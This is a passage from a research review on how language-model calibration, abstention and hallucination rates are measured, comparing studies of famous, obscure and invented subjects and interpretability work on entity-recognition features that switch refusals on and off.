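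Researchers who compute confidence from agreement between samples should use separate samples for that as well. They should also use different questions for adjusting the confidence scores and for testing the result. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used 500 questions for the adjustment and 2,000 others from the same source for the test, so an adjustment could not score well just by fitting the questions used to make it.

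In a simulation, Aijaz and colleagues had Gemma-4-12B respond to an Arabic question only if a first sampled answer was correct, then scored a different sample. About 19% of the scored answers were wrong. Scoring the first sample would have hidden these errors and given an error rate of zero.

### Three measures of confidence

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct:

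calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The result depends on the number of bins and their boundaries, which makes figures from different studies hard to compare.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If each bin contains only answers with the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

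Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between a bin's confidence and its accuracy. It measures miscalibration, so it should be small. Resolution is the average squared gap between a bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It should be large, because a large value means that accuracy differs across confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, a, and equals a(1 − a). A better Brier score can therefore come from better calibration, better resolution or an easier set of answers.

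AUROC, the measure of discrimination, uses only the order of the confidence figures and counts ties as half.

All three can look good when pooled across topics even if the model cannot tell what it knows within a topic. Return to topics A, B and C, with 100 questions each, and give every answer a confidence equal to the topic's average accuracy:

| Topic | Confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
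|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (known) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| B (partly known) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C (unknown) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| All together | 0.50 on average | 0 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

These figures use the expected numbers of right and wrong answers. The pooled AUROC is high because most right answers come from topic A and most wrong ones from topic C. The model's confidence reflects only the topic, which is enough for A and C but not for B. On topic B, a model that gave 95% confidence to the known half and 5% to the rest would have an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.05, and its calibration error would still be zero. With a threshold of 0.75, the model in the table abstains on all of topic B and misses the 40 points it could have earned there.

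Every measure therefore has to be reported by group, but the right grouping depends on the kind of partial knowledge being studied. To test whether a model can separate the facts it knows from those it doesn't, researchers need to calculate AUROC within a topic. If they instead group questions with similar success rates, and confidence depends only on the question, AUROC will be close to 0.50 however good the confidence is, so calibration is more useful for those groups. If a model never answers correctly in a group, AUROC is undefined, because there are no right answers to compare with wrong ones.

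Small groups also make calibration look worse than it is, especially for partly known questions. If a model's confidence exactly matches its 50% chance of success on each of 100 questions, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 4 percentage points between its confidence and its observed accuracy. With a 98% chance of success, the average gap is only about 1 point. A study could therefore find larger calibration errors on partly known questions even if the model's confidence were equally accurate in every group. A fair comparison requires more questions or a correction for this effect.

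### What a hallucination rate divides by

Researchers also disagree about how to count fabrications. Kim and colleagues examined 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Even papers that count the same wrong answers may divide them by different totals.

Sun and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, including those the model declines. *KGHaluBench (2026)*, a test built from a database of linked facts, leaves abstentions out of the total when it checks whether a response describes the right subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including abstentions and partly correct answers. *MedMemoryBench (2026)*, a test of memory in health-care assistants, uses nearly the same measure. For long responses,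 researchers often measure the share of claims that lack support.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, lists SimpleQA results for eight older models, including these two:

| | o1-preview | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42.7% | 5.1% |
| Wrong | 48.1% | 19.6% |
| Abstained | 9.2% | 75.3% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 48.1% | 19.6% |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 53.0% | 79.4% |
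| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 83.9% | 20.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku gave fewer wrong answers, but a much larger share of its answers were wrong. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs the error rate among attempted questions. Estimating how many false answers a system will give requires the error rate among all questions.

The third measure is meant to show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but it also falls when the model abstains on questions it does know. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 30 wrong out of the 50 it didn't answer correctly, or 60%. If it then declines 25 of the questions it got right before, the rate falls to 30 out of 75, or 40%, although the model makes as many errors as before.

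The rate of unsupported claims depends on the length of the response. A response with 2 unsupported claims out of 40 has a rate of 5%, while one with 1 out of 5 has a rate of 20% despite containing fewer of them. Short factual answers usually make one claim each, so for them this rate is the same as the rate among attempted questions.

To test fairly whether fabrication peaks on partly known questions, wrong answers should be divided by all the questions in each group, not just the attempted ones. Almost every answer to an unknown question is wrong, so the error rate among attempted questions will be near 100% for unknown questions even if the model answers very few of them. In the earlier example, the model answers 90 of 100 partly known questions and 20 of 100 unknown ones. Out of all questions, it answers 45% of the partly known ones wrongly and about 20% of the unknown ones, so it fabricates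 more often on the partly known ones. Out of attempted questions, the rates are 50% and about 100%, which wrongly suggests the opposite.

The choice also affects how large an improvement looks. Aijaz and colleagues report that their simulated check cut hallucinations 56-fold, from 90.3% to 1.6% of all questions. Among attempted questions, the rate fell roughly five-fold, from about 91% to 19%. Most of the 56-fold reduction came from answering far fewer questions.

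### Proposals from 2026

Ravikumar proposes reporting a model's score at every threshold rather than at one, which covers every possible penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1 point (a threshold of 0.5), o1-preview scores −5.4 per 100 questions and Claude 3 Haiku −14.5. With a penalty of 2 points, they score −53.5 and −34.1. The order reverses at a threshold of about 0.57. A single ranking would hide both this reversal and the fact that always abstaining, which scores zero, beats both models at any threshold above 0.47.

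Such a sweep only rescores answers the model has already given, so it does not show whether the model would abstain more if told that errors would be penalized. Kalai and colleagues tested this by stating the penalty in the question.

Ravikumar also wants abstention rates and scores broken down by group, but considers it an open problem to sort questions by what each model knows, and suggests grouping them by subject or difficulty for now. Grouping by subject would reveal the poor discrimination in topic B, but not how well calibrated a model is on questions it gets right half the time.

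Şenol and colleagues asked 14 models to report their confidence after each response, and to report 0 if they had given no answer. The share of abstentions followed by exactly 0 ranged from 7% to 80% across models. Some models instead reported figures such as 95%, which may have been their confidence in the decision to abstain. Such a figure is not the probability that an answer is correct, because there is no answer.

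They therefore compute calibration only on answers the model gave without hedging. On their scale, where 1 means no calibration error, this change lowered one model's score by 0.225 and raised another's by 0.145. The argument is sound, but the change makes models harder to compare. A model that answers only the easiest questions may look well calibrated for that reason alone. As Ravikumar points out, calibration figures should therefore be reported with coverage, and they are strictly comparable only at the same coverage.

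The method also relies on telling hedges from plain answers. In a sample of 560 responses, human reviewers judged some to be hedges or abstentions, and the automatic rules classified 23% of these as plain answers. The calibration score therefore included responses it was meant to exclude. The overall ranking also depends on the mix of questions. When Şenol and colleagues gave their four kinds of question equal weight in the calibration score, Claude 5 Sonnet fell from first to fourth place.

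## What tests on known, obscure and invented subjects show

Researchers have rarely tested abstention on questions sorted by how often a model answers them correctly. More often they compare famous subjects with obscure ones, or real subjects with invented ones, and treat the obscure ones as partly known. Some of these comparisons support the claim that partial knowledge makes abstention hardest and others contradict it, partly because a model does not necessarily have partial knowledge of an obscure subject.

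### Obscure subjects against invented ones

The most direct comparison is a side experiment in *HalluHard*. The researchers wrote 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Four groups covered real artworks, invented artworks, real research papers and invented research papers. The other three covered geography, history and science, and asked for facts that were either extremely obscure or made up. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists who exhibit in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Real and invented items shared the same question templates, so wording could not explain differences in results.

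One question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, an invented artwork. Models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers, and gave false answers more often about real ones. The gap was large, which matters because with only 50 questions in a group, one model's rate can have a standard error of 7 percentage points.

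The explanation in *HalluHard* is that a guess about an obscure subject has some chance of being right. This hypothesis assumes, first, that an obscure real painting has usually left some trace in the training text, while an invented one has left no consistent trace, and second, that the model has learned to guess whenever a guess might be rewarded. The experiment tested neither assumption, because it did not measure how often the items appeared in the training text or vary the reward for guessing.

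The second step also fits some questions badly. One asked for the DOI (the long identifying code) of a paper on blood plasma donors that has six citations. A model that has not memorised the code has practically no chance of guessing it, so a slightly better chance of success is unlikely to be why it answers. A simpler explanation is that the title looks like that of a real paper, and models tend to answer when the subject looks real.

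The invented items may also have been easy to recognize as invented from their names. The geography questions included a "Mount Everbriar", and the science questions included a protein called "Translocase-Z". If such names sound fictional, a model could decline to answer without being able to tell what it knows.

The researchers also did not measure whether the models could answer the obscure questions on some tries. If a model never gives the right dimensions for *Surface 6*, the question is unknown to it, even though the painting is real. The experiment therefore shows that models fabricate more about obscure real things than about invented ones, but not that they fabricate more on partly known questions than on unknown ones. The pattern also varied with the model. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning turned on, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite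 trend.

### Knowing the subject but not the details

Partial knowledge of a topic is easier to see in longer answers. *KGHaluBench* picks subjects at random from the public database Wikidata and asks a model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check first compares the response with a Wikipedia description of the subject. If the response is about the right subject, a second check looks for the three details.

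Five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first check, on what the subject is, in 54.75% of attempted responses, compared with 11.91% for the larger proprietary models. Errors of detail fell by only about half, from about 51.5% to about 27%. About 40% of the larger models' responses had exactly one of the three details wrong, and 19% had two or three wrong. A typical response from a strong model thus mixes correct and incorrect claims.

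Two features of the scoring make the second comparison less certain. The check counts a missing detail as an error, so some of the 27% are omissions rather than fabrications. It also examines details only in responses that pass the first check. Larger models pass that check on more subjects, presumably including more obscure ones, whose details are harder to get right. If the models were compared on the same subjects, the larger models' advantage in detail would probably be greater. The automatic checks also disagreed with human reviewers on about 21% of responses at the first stage and 12% of details at the second.

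The main test in *HalluHard*, which uses conversations where models must cite a source for each factual claim, shows a similar split. On questions drawn from research papers, GPT-5.2 with reasoning but without web search gave an incorrect reference for 28% of its claims, while 74% attributed something to the source that the source did not support. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 39% and 84%. With web search, incorrect references fell to 6–7% for both models, but unsupported content was still 52% for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Opus. The researchers suggest that titles are repeated across the web, whereas the details of a paper mostly appear only in its full text.

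If this holds generally, partial knowledge will become a larger share of the problem as models improve, because they will less often know nothing about a subject and more often know the subject but lack the detail. But neither test measured whether models were worse at deciding when to abstain on subjects they partly knew.

### Invented names that look familiar

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on two kinds of invented names. The first were names of businesses, events and products made up by language models, such as Storyhouse, a supposed Hong Kong bookstore. How often a tested model treated a name as real depended on which model had invented it, so two models proposed names, a third combined them, and the three rotated roles. The researchers then searched the web to confirm that nothing had the resulting name. They made the second kind by swapping words between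 the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked the results, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, against databases of real names.

A model failed if its response treated the invented thing as real. All 13 models failed more often on the recombined names, with an average failure rate of 58% versus 24%.

Bang and colleagues also asked the models 5,000 short questions about real subjects, drawn from Wikipedia articles ranging from obscure to well known. Multiplying the share of questions each model answered by the share of those answers that were wrong gives a rate that can be set beside the other two:

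| Model | Wrong answers, real subjects | Accepted, invented businesses, events and products | Accepted, recombined species and medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12% | 2% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24% | 13% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 19% | 66% |
| Mistral Nemo | 75% | 76% | 91% |

Of the 13 models, 11 fabricated more about real subjects than about invented businesses, events and products, as in the *HalluHard* experiment. But nine of the 13 clearly fabricated more about the recombined names than about real subjects. The comparison is rough, because the questions about real subjects required one exact fact, while the prompts about invented names were open requests for information. Still, GPT-4o's results for two sets of invented names differed by 47 points, so it cannot be a general rule that models abstain on things that don't exist.

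A recombined name contains real parts, so a model can take some of its answer from the name itself. When asked about *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model described a flowering plant native to Mexico in the genus *Koponeniella*, which it took from the name, and added that it could confidently provide nothing more. Recombined names don't always fool models, though. GPT-4o accepted 91% of the recombined bacteria but only 22% of the recombined medicines. Training models to be careful about medical advice may explain some of the difference.

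Bang and colleagues also came close to testing partial knowledge directly. They set the invented businesses and events in places whose names were rare, moderately common or very common in books. The main text reports that models accepted the fewest inventions as real in the moderately common places, but an appendix reports that they accepted the most there. The researchers' explanation fits only the appendix. They suggest that a model can recognize that it has no information about a rare place, and has enough about a very common one to spot a fake, but is unsure about the places in between. The result is weak evidence until the contradiction is resolved. Even if the appendix is right, the result concerns partial knowledge of the place, since a model can't have any knowledge of a business that doesn't exist.

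On questions about real subjects, the results depended heavily on how readily each model refused to answer. Llama and Claude models refused more often as subjects became more obscure. Llama 3.1 405B refused 57% of the questions overall, and its error rate on those it answered stayed about the same from well-known subjects to obscure ones, as one would expect if it refused the questions it was most likely to get wrong. GPT-4o refused only 4%, rarely refused even on the most obscure subjects, and made more errors on them.

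### How refusals change as recognition falls

Li and Shi (2026) cover much more of the range between famous and unknown in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other subjects, and told them to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. They counted a subject as recognised if the model gave at least one specific, correct fact that was not in the question. On average, 98% of the models recognised a Nobel laureate in physics, and about 12% recognised a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

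On average, models refused most often for the least recognised groups and almost never for the best known. But this average combines models that refused readily with models that never refused and always produced a confident biography. For models that never refuse, less knowledge means more fabrication. Across all the models, 84,518 responses showed real knowledge of the subject, while 43,831 neither showed such knowledge nor refused.

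The clearest figures concern 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, which Li and Shi ranked by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages in the first year. The last column below is what remains after subtracting recognition and refusals:

| Events, by page views | Recognised | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed tenth | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| Third tenth | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Fifth tenth | 77% | 6% | 17% |
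| Eighth tenth | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| Most viewed tenth | 95% | 1% | 4% |

The last column is an upper limit on fabrication, because it includes vague responses and ones that only restated the question. It rises as events become less known, with no peak in the middle. However, 61% of models recognised even the least viewed events, so the table covers only well-known and partly known events. It doesn't show whether fabrication would keep rising or start to fall for events that almost no model recognised.

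The same figures suggest that a familiar subject makes refusal less likely when knowledge is missing. Among responses that failed to show knowledge of the event, about 32% were refusals for the least viewed 30% of events, 26% for the middle 40% and 15% for the most viewed 30%. This may partly reflect which models failed, since those that do not recognise a very famous event are probably the weakest in the group and may also be the ones that never refuse.

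In a separate experiment, Li and Shi compared real unknown subjects with invented ones more directly. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked each model which name it knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither. When one name was invented and the other was known to the model, the models preferred the invented one, or called it a tie, in 1 of 684 cases. When the other name was instead a real one that the model did not know, they chose the wrong one in 9–14% of cases and chose neither in another 14–23%.

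These models could tell names they knew from invented ones almost perfectly, but less reliably from real names they did not know. Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, which relied on a single earlier response per name.

The models did not make more mistakes when the unknown name was the more famous of the two. They claimed to know the famous name better in at most 9% of these cases, and in 35–64% they abstained, saying they recognised neither. The samples were small, between 14 and 69 pairs per model, and choosing between two names is easier than deciding whether to answer a question about one. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a familiar name always leads to a confident false answer.

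### Overconfidence where models know least

If confidence is least accurate in the middle, it should be better at both ends of the scale. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, found a steadier pattern. They asked three older models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. The films were the best-known subjects and the players the least known. Each cell below gives the share of correct answers, followed by how far the model's average confidence exceeded it:

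| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 95%, over by 4 points | 73%, over by 21 | 35%, over by 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73%, over by 18 | 39%, over by 41 | 13%, over by 47 |
| Qwen2 7B | 43%, over by 39 | 26%, over by 52 | 10%, over by 65 |

Every model was most overconfident where it was least accurate. Within each dataset, Ni and colleagues measured how close a model's confidence in each answer was to 1 if the answer was right and to 0 if it was wrong. They compared this score with three kinds of popularity: the subject's, the correct answer's, and how often the two appear together in Wikipedia. In 26 of 27 comparisons, confidence matched correctness more closely when popularity was higher. The exception was Llama 3 on basketball players, where a player's popularity made almost no difference.

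A correlation like this describes an overall trend and could miss a small dip in the middle, although the measure used makes such a dip more likely to appear. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence, its confidence is 0.5 away from the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a 10% or 90% chance, accurate confidence would be only 0.18 away on average. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look worst in the middle, but these models looked worst at the bottom because they were so overconfident there.

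The result resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding in psychology that people who perform worst at a task tend to overestimate themselves most. In models, as in people, this pattern can arise even if the least competent are no worse at judging themselves. A model that reported 75% confidence on everything would be overconfident by 65 points on a topic where it got 10% right and underconfident by 15 points on one where it got 90% right. Qwen2 was close to this, since its accuracy was 33 points lower on basketball players than on films, but its confidence was only 8 points lower.

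Ni and colleagues' measure of confidence probably exaggerates the problem, because it averages the probabilities of the word-pieces in an answer. Suppose a model gives the first piece of a name a probability of 30% and each of the next two 95%, because the rest of the name is obvious once it has begun. The average is 73%, but the model gives the whole name a probability of only 27%. A fairer measure would reduce the overconfidence in the table, but it is hard to say by how much, or whether the reduction would be the same for each kind of question.

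In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the subject's popularity was more closely related to the model's confidence than to its accuracy. When the models were wrong, they often gave an answer that was more famous than the correct one but appeared with the subject less often, such as a large city in place of a player's birthplace. Predictions of whether an answer was right improved by an average of 5.24% when the popularity figures were added to the model's confidence.

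*HalluHard* also found a similar gradient in programming, where it counted responses that used packages, functions or arguments that don't exist. For GPT-5 without reasoning, the share was 29% in Python, 47% in R, 62% in Elixir and 63% in Scala. Python is by far the most common of these languages in public code, and every model did best in it except Gemini 3 Pro, which did equally well in R, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which did very slightly better in R. The gap was narrower for stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which ranged from 20% in Python to 30% in R. However, the models have some knowledge of all four languages, so the comparison covers only the upper part of the familiarity scale.

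### Whether the results conflict

Placing the tests on one scale removes much of the disagreement between their results. The least popular basketball players in the study by Ni and colleagues were real people with Wikidata entries, so they fall close to the middle of the scale in *HalluHard*. Overconfidence could grow as subjects go from famous to obscure, then shrink for subjects absent from the training data.

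In that case, the worst point would come where a model knows well under half the answers. Qwen2 got 10% of the basketball questions right, and a model's chance of producing the DOI of a paper with six citations must be lower still. Such questions are close to unknown for the model, even though the player or paper may have appeared in its training data. Calling them "the middle" confuses how much a model has seen of a subject with how likely it is to answer a question about it correctly.

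No model can know anything about the recombined species names, which were invented, yet GPT-4o accepted two-thirds of them. They rank lowest on knowledge but not on familiarity, so a single scale can't account for all the results. Explaining them takes at least two quantities: how real the subject looks to the model, and whether the model has the fact. Most of the fabrication in these tests occurs where the subject looks real and the fact is missing, as with an obscure painting, a recombined plant name or a well-known person's less-known details. However, this explanation came after the results, and none of these experiments varied the two quantities separately. The pairs of names that Li and Shi used also show that strong models sometimes resist a famous name.

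The location of the peak in fabrication also depends on how often a model answers. If a model answers 95% of the questions about subjects where 40% of its answers are right, it fabricates on 57% of the questions. On subjects where only 2% of its answers are right, it fabricates less often only if it answers fewer than 58% of the questions. GPT-4o accepted invented businesses, events and products at rates well below 58%, but accepted invented species and medicines at rates above 58%. The location of the peak therefore depends partly on training and the choice of test, not only on what the model knows.

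### How the three versions of the claim fare

In the one study here that measured confidence across levels of popularity, models were most overconfident about the subjects they most often got wrong. This is evidence against the idea that calibration is worst at intermediate accuracy. The study used older models and a measure that inflated their confidence, so the exact figures should not be given much weight, but the pattern was the same for all three models. Models might still be better calibrated on invented subjects than on obscure real ones, but no one has tested both in the same way.

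**(b) The choice to answer or abstain is most often wrong on subjects the model partly knows.** Part of this claim is true by arithmetic, and the rest has some support. When three strong models were asked which of two names they knew better, they almost never chose an invented name over one they knew, but they made that mistake in 9–14% of cases when the unknown name was real. So recognising the limits of one's knowledge is harder among real subjects than between real and invented ones. Models that rarely abstain, however, will make the most wrong choices on the subjects they know least, because they answer anyway and are nearly always wrong. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would count both false answers and needless abstentions on questions sorted by the model's success rate.

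Many models fabricate more often about obscure real subjects than about well-known subjects or invented ones with no familiar parts. This pattern does not hold for most of the models in *HalluLens* when the invented names are recombined from real ones, or for models that seldom refuse anything. It also remains untested for questions a model gets right about half the time, which may well produce fewer fabrications than questions about obscure subjects that it almost never gets right.

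## Choosing a confidence signal that tracks the answer and not the name

A confidence signal can reflect how real a subject looks to a model or whether the model knows the fact asked for. Only the second kind of signal can show which of James Frida Zhu's six attributes the model knows. Research on models' inner workings suggests that whether a model refuses depends largely on whether it recognises the name.

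### How a familiar name turns refusal off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, gets from a question to an answer. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and worked out which features strengthen or suppress which others. For questions about people, the process runs roughly as follows:

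1. Refusal is the default. Features that lead the model to decline are active unless something suppresses them.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities.
3. Those features suppress the refusal features, and the model answers.
4. An unfamiliar name does not activate them, so the model declines.

A model can fail to abstain when it recognizes a name but lacks the fact asked for. The familiar name can turn refusal off, and the model then fabricates an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an example involving the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. To the extent that refusal depends on the name, it stays the same for every question about a person, including the ones the model can't answer.

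Lindsey and colleagues checked their findings by suppressing or injecting features and watching the output change. But they studied examples from only one model, and their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore showed that fabrication can arise this way, but not how much of it does. The switch also responds to things other than names. In an example from a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, prompting Claude to role-play as a small child strengthens an "I don't know" feature, even though the model can normally answer the question.

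### Turning recognition up and down

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. One direction was active on names such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on names the model did not recognise, such as Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, and "Turquoise Submarine". Both directions worked for players, films, cities and songs.

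To test whether these directions affect refusals, researchers added a multiple of one direction to the model's activity while it processed a question. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of a sample of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly, though in one case it made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown. These results show that the directions have a causal effect on refusals.

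The tests added activity about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, so they show what the directions can do under a strong intervention. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues also found the directions in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, which suggests that post-training made refusals use a recognition mechanism that already existed.

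The experiment could not show whether the directions separate known facts from unknown ones about the same subject. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, however many others it got wrong, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. They also read the signal at the last token of the name, in prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". Because these models process text from left to right, the activity at that point is identical whether the rest of the prompt is about the director or the year of release, so a signal read there can only be about the film.

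### Famous athletes and false details

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured recognition and correctness on the same subjects. The study tested four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Each model received 504 prompts, covering 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented names were plausible in Polish, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Each prompt asked for one sentence saying who or what the name was.

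Brzezinka read the model's activity at the last word-piece of the prompt, before the model had generated any of its answer. The main measure was how widely the activity was spread across the neurons in a layer. If neuron i has activity aᵢ, its share is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²,

and the inverse participation ratio is Σ pᵢ². If 10 neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the ratio is 1/10. With 1,000 equally active neurons it is 1/1,000. The idea is that recalling something concentrates activity in fewer neurons. A second measure, the entropy of the same shares, rises as activity spreads out. Neither needs labelled examples, except to choose the best layer and measure. Brzezinka also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the model's internal activity.

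The better of the two spread measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and model size, and the probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Odd spelling in the invented names could explain part of this, but famous athletes were just as easy to separate from obscure real ones (0.97 to 1.00). Obscure athletes were much harder to separate from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82) than from famous ones.

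For athletes, Brzezinka also drew five answers per name and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge those about the famous ones. A name counted as correct only if all five answers were. The strict judgement had no rubric, while the lenient one tolerated omissions and cut-off answers but not invented major achievements. The last two rows use the lenient judgement and show how well internal signals separated the famous athletes the model got right from the others:

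| Bielik model | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous against invented, spread of activity (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Famous athletes correct, strict (of 42) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Famous athletes correct, lenient (of 42) | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |
| Right against wrong, spread of activity (AUROC) | too few correct | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Right against wrong, probe (AUROC) | too few correct | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

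The smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it rarely described a famous one without a mistake. A typical error was to identify the athlete correctly but add a made-up title.

Choosing the best layer after the fact also inflates the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. Even with 84 names, randomly shuffled labels gave about 0.65 on average, and 0.70 to 0.74 one time in twenty. With 42 names, scores from chance alone can be even higher. The probe's 0.93 for the largest model is promising, but it rests on nine athletes with errors, and other ways of dividing right from wrong gave inconsistent results.

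The study has one author, and Claude models did all the judging. Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences in AUROC below about 0.05. The gap between near-perfect recognition and poor accuracy is far larger than that, but the evidence on correctness covers only athletes.

### What Gemma refused

Bielik's recognition signal had almost no effect on whether it refused. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, two were refusals and one was a hedge. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals. To check whether the findings were specific to Bielik, Brzezinka gave the same prompts to two of Google's Gemma-4 models. The smaller one, Gemma-4-E4B, did not consistently refuse any name. Gemma-4-12B refused on all five tries for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones. Its refusals show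 that the prompt does not rule out refusal, so Bielik's failure to refuse probably comes from its training.

In *HalluHard*, models answered more readily about obscure real subjects than about invented ones. The Gemma result counts against treating this as a general rule, but it is not good evidence for the opposite rule, because the gap between 28 and 24 athletes is smaller than its standard error. The two results may differ because "Roman Lewandowicz" sounds like a real person, whereas some of the invented names in *HalluHard* sounded fictional.

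Gemma's famous athletes are a better example of partial knowledge. By the strict judgement, Gemma-4-12B gave five correct answers for only 7 of the 42, and it refused every time for another 7. At least 28 were neither always correct nor always refused, and most of these presumably received at least one false answer. By comparison, the model answered at least once for only 14 obscure athletes and 18 invented ones. The comparison is rough because the strict judge sometimes marked cut-off answers as wrong, but it suggests that false answers were most widespread among athletes whose names were familiar to the model but whose details were not.

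In the follow-up *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether recognition drives Gemma-4-12B's refusals. Steering the model's activity along a familiarity direction at one layer could raise refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower them on unknown names from 73% to zero. Without steering, the seven famous athletes it refused to answer about mostly had weaker familiarity signals than the others (AUROC 0.96). Among obscure and invented names, familiarity barely predicted refusals (AUROC about 0.6), but activity in later layers did predict them. Recognition is therefore only part of what determines a refusal. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, similarly reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

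The follow-up also covered 1,200 real Polish subjects, from obscure to famous, and 12 models. In the largest Bielik model, familiarity rose with Wikipedia page views (a rank correlation of 0.57). The share of correct answers also rose, from 6% for the least viewed tenth of subjects to 68% for the most viewed tenth. In Gemma-4-12B, the correlation between familiarity and page views was only 0.09. A familiarity signal can help predict errors when subjects differ widely in fame, at least in some models, but signals taken after the model had answered predicted errors better on average.

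### Agreement between answers

One way to look at the answer is to generate several and see whether they agree. Wording gets in the way, since "a footballer" and "plays football" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by first grouping answers by meaning. If a share qₖ of the answers falls in group k, a simple version of the measure is

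H = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ.

Five answers that all mean the same thing give 0, three that say "footballer" and two that say "ski jumper" give 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61.

Checking agreement across repeated tries suits a question that a model gets right on some tries and wrong on others. If the model answers Oasis on five of eight tries and gives various other answers on the rest, the share of tries in the largest group is a direct estimate of its chance of being right. Agreement doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

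Brzezinka computed semantic entropy from the five answers about each athlete. For the largest Bielik model, entropy averaged 0.26 for famous athletes, 1.29 for obscure ones and 0.97 for invented ones, so its answers contradicted each other more about obscure real athletes than about invented ones. Semantic entropy separated famous athletes from invented ones less well than the internal signals did, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83.

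Brzezinka's comparison of semantic entropy with internal signals does not show that semantic entropy tracks the answer any better than a good familiarity signal would. Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy is better at detecting correctness, but tested it on all 126 athletes and the internal signals on only the 42 famous ones. Across all 126, recognising famous names is nearly enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a signal perfectly separated famous athletes from the others but was no better than chance among the famous ones. If the model got no obscure athlete fully right, that signal would have an AUROC of 0.84, 0.86 and 0.89 in the three larger models. Semantic entropy scored 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87.

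### Errors that follow real associations

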